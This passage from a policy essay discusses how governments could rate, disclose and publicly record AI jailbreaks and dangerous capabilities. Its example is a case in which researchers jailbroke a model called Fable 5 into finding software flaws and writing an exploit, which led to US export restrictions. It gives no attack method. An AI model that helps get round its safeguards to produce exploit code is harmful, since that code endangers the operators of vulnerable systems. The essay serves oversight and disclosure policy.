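A serious objection to Anthropic's scale is that the companies drafting it sell AI models or access to them, so they benefit if most jailbreaks are rated minor. Their defenders can reply that these companies know the attacks best, that Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft, and that nobody can lower the total once the assessors have added up the four scores. But this last safeguard works only if the assessors score honestly. A sensible compromise would let companies help write the scale but have government testers do the scoring and publish all four numbers.

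Government scoring would strain CAISI's small budget, because trying each attack on several companies' models takes staff time and computing power. The centre could limit the work by accepting developers' own scores for minor cases and checking a sample of those scores.

### Disclosing a danger that nobody can patch

Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. This works fairly well for jailbreaks. Anthropic now takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Under the CNAS plan, officials would also decide when to publish, which would help when the same technique works on several companies' models and one company is slower to fix its model.

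Coordinated disclosure works less well for a dangerous capability. If a model is good at breaking into networks, no fix will make the finding safe to publish. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or limit who gets the model, but outsiders also have to protect themselves. A disclosure scheme for capabilities would therefore need to include an early warning to defenders and a set date for telling the public, because waiting for a complete fix could keep the finding secret forever.

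Open models are the most urgent case. UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3's cyber skills four days before the planned release of its weights. They could have used that time to tell the operators of vulnerable systems what to repair first. An early warning could also advertise the model to criminals, which is a fair concern, but they will probably try a new open model anyway. A small hospital may not hear about the model without a warning.

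Such schemes would be more reliable if the testing bodies had a basis in law. Parliament could give UK AISI a right to test models, a duty to warn people at risk, or a right to a reply from ministers, without giving it the power to block launches. Ministers worry that forcing companies to cooperate would spoil the institute's good relations with them. This is a better argument against forced testing than against a duty to reply, which binds ministers rather than developers. A company might still share less if it expected an embarrassing recommendation, but a right of access would reduce that risk. Until a law is passed, ministers could promise to reply to recommendations voluntarily.

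### A public record for the Fable 5 case

As an illustration, the table uses public information to fill in a short record of the American restrictions. No government has issued such a form. "Supported" means public evidence is enough to fill in the entry, "partly" means an important piece is missing, and "blank" means the government hasn't publicly given an answer.

| Entry | What the public record allows | Status |
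|---|---|---|
| Finding | Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. This comes mainly from Anthropic, without a government assessment. | Partly |
| Severity | No official rating. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, and officials called it serious. | Blank |
| Legal basis | Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. | Supported |
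| Action | From 12 June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government eased this for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted it for both models on 30 June. | Supported |
| Reasons | The risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. The evaluation behind this is unpublished. | Partly |
| Condition for lifting | No published test or standard that Anthropic had to meet. | Blank |
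| Review date | None. | Blank |

The government could have stated the severity, the condition for lifting the order, and a review date without helping an attacker. The severity could have been a single number. The condition might have been that CAISI confirmed the technique and its close variants no longer worked, and the review date might have been two weeks after the order. If the government was worried about who was using the models, the condition could have concerned Anthropic's checks on its customers instead. Either way, the company and its users would have known what had to change and when the order would be reviewed.

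Officials had less than a day between receiving Amazon's report and sending the letter, so a record written in that time could be wrong. They could mark the severity as provisional and correct it on the review date. Publishing the record would not have alerted attackers to the jailbreak, because taking two of the world's most capable models offline had already done that. If nobody outside knew about a flaw, officials could wait to publish until it was repaired.

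The paperwork for publishing responses looks manageable. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025 alone and follows each of them for years. Most evaluations would need only a line or two to record that officials had seen the result and decided not to act.

A harder problem is that officials could avoid the form by making an informal request instead of an order. They have already made such a request for GPT-5.6. A duty that covered only legal orders would make informal requests more attractive, so the record would have to include them. For GPT-5.6, it would need to show who made the request, what finding (if any) prompted it, and when it was due to end.
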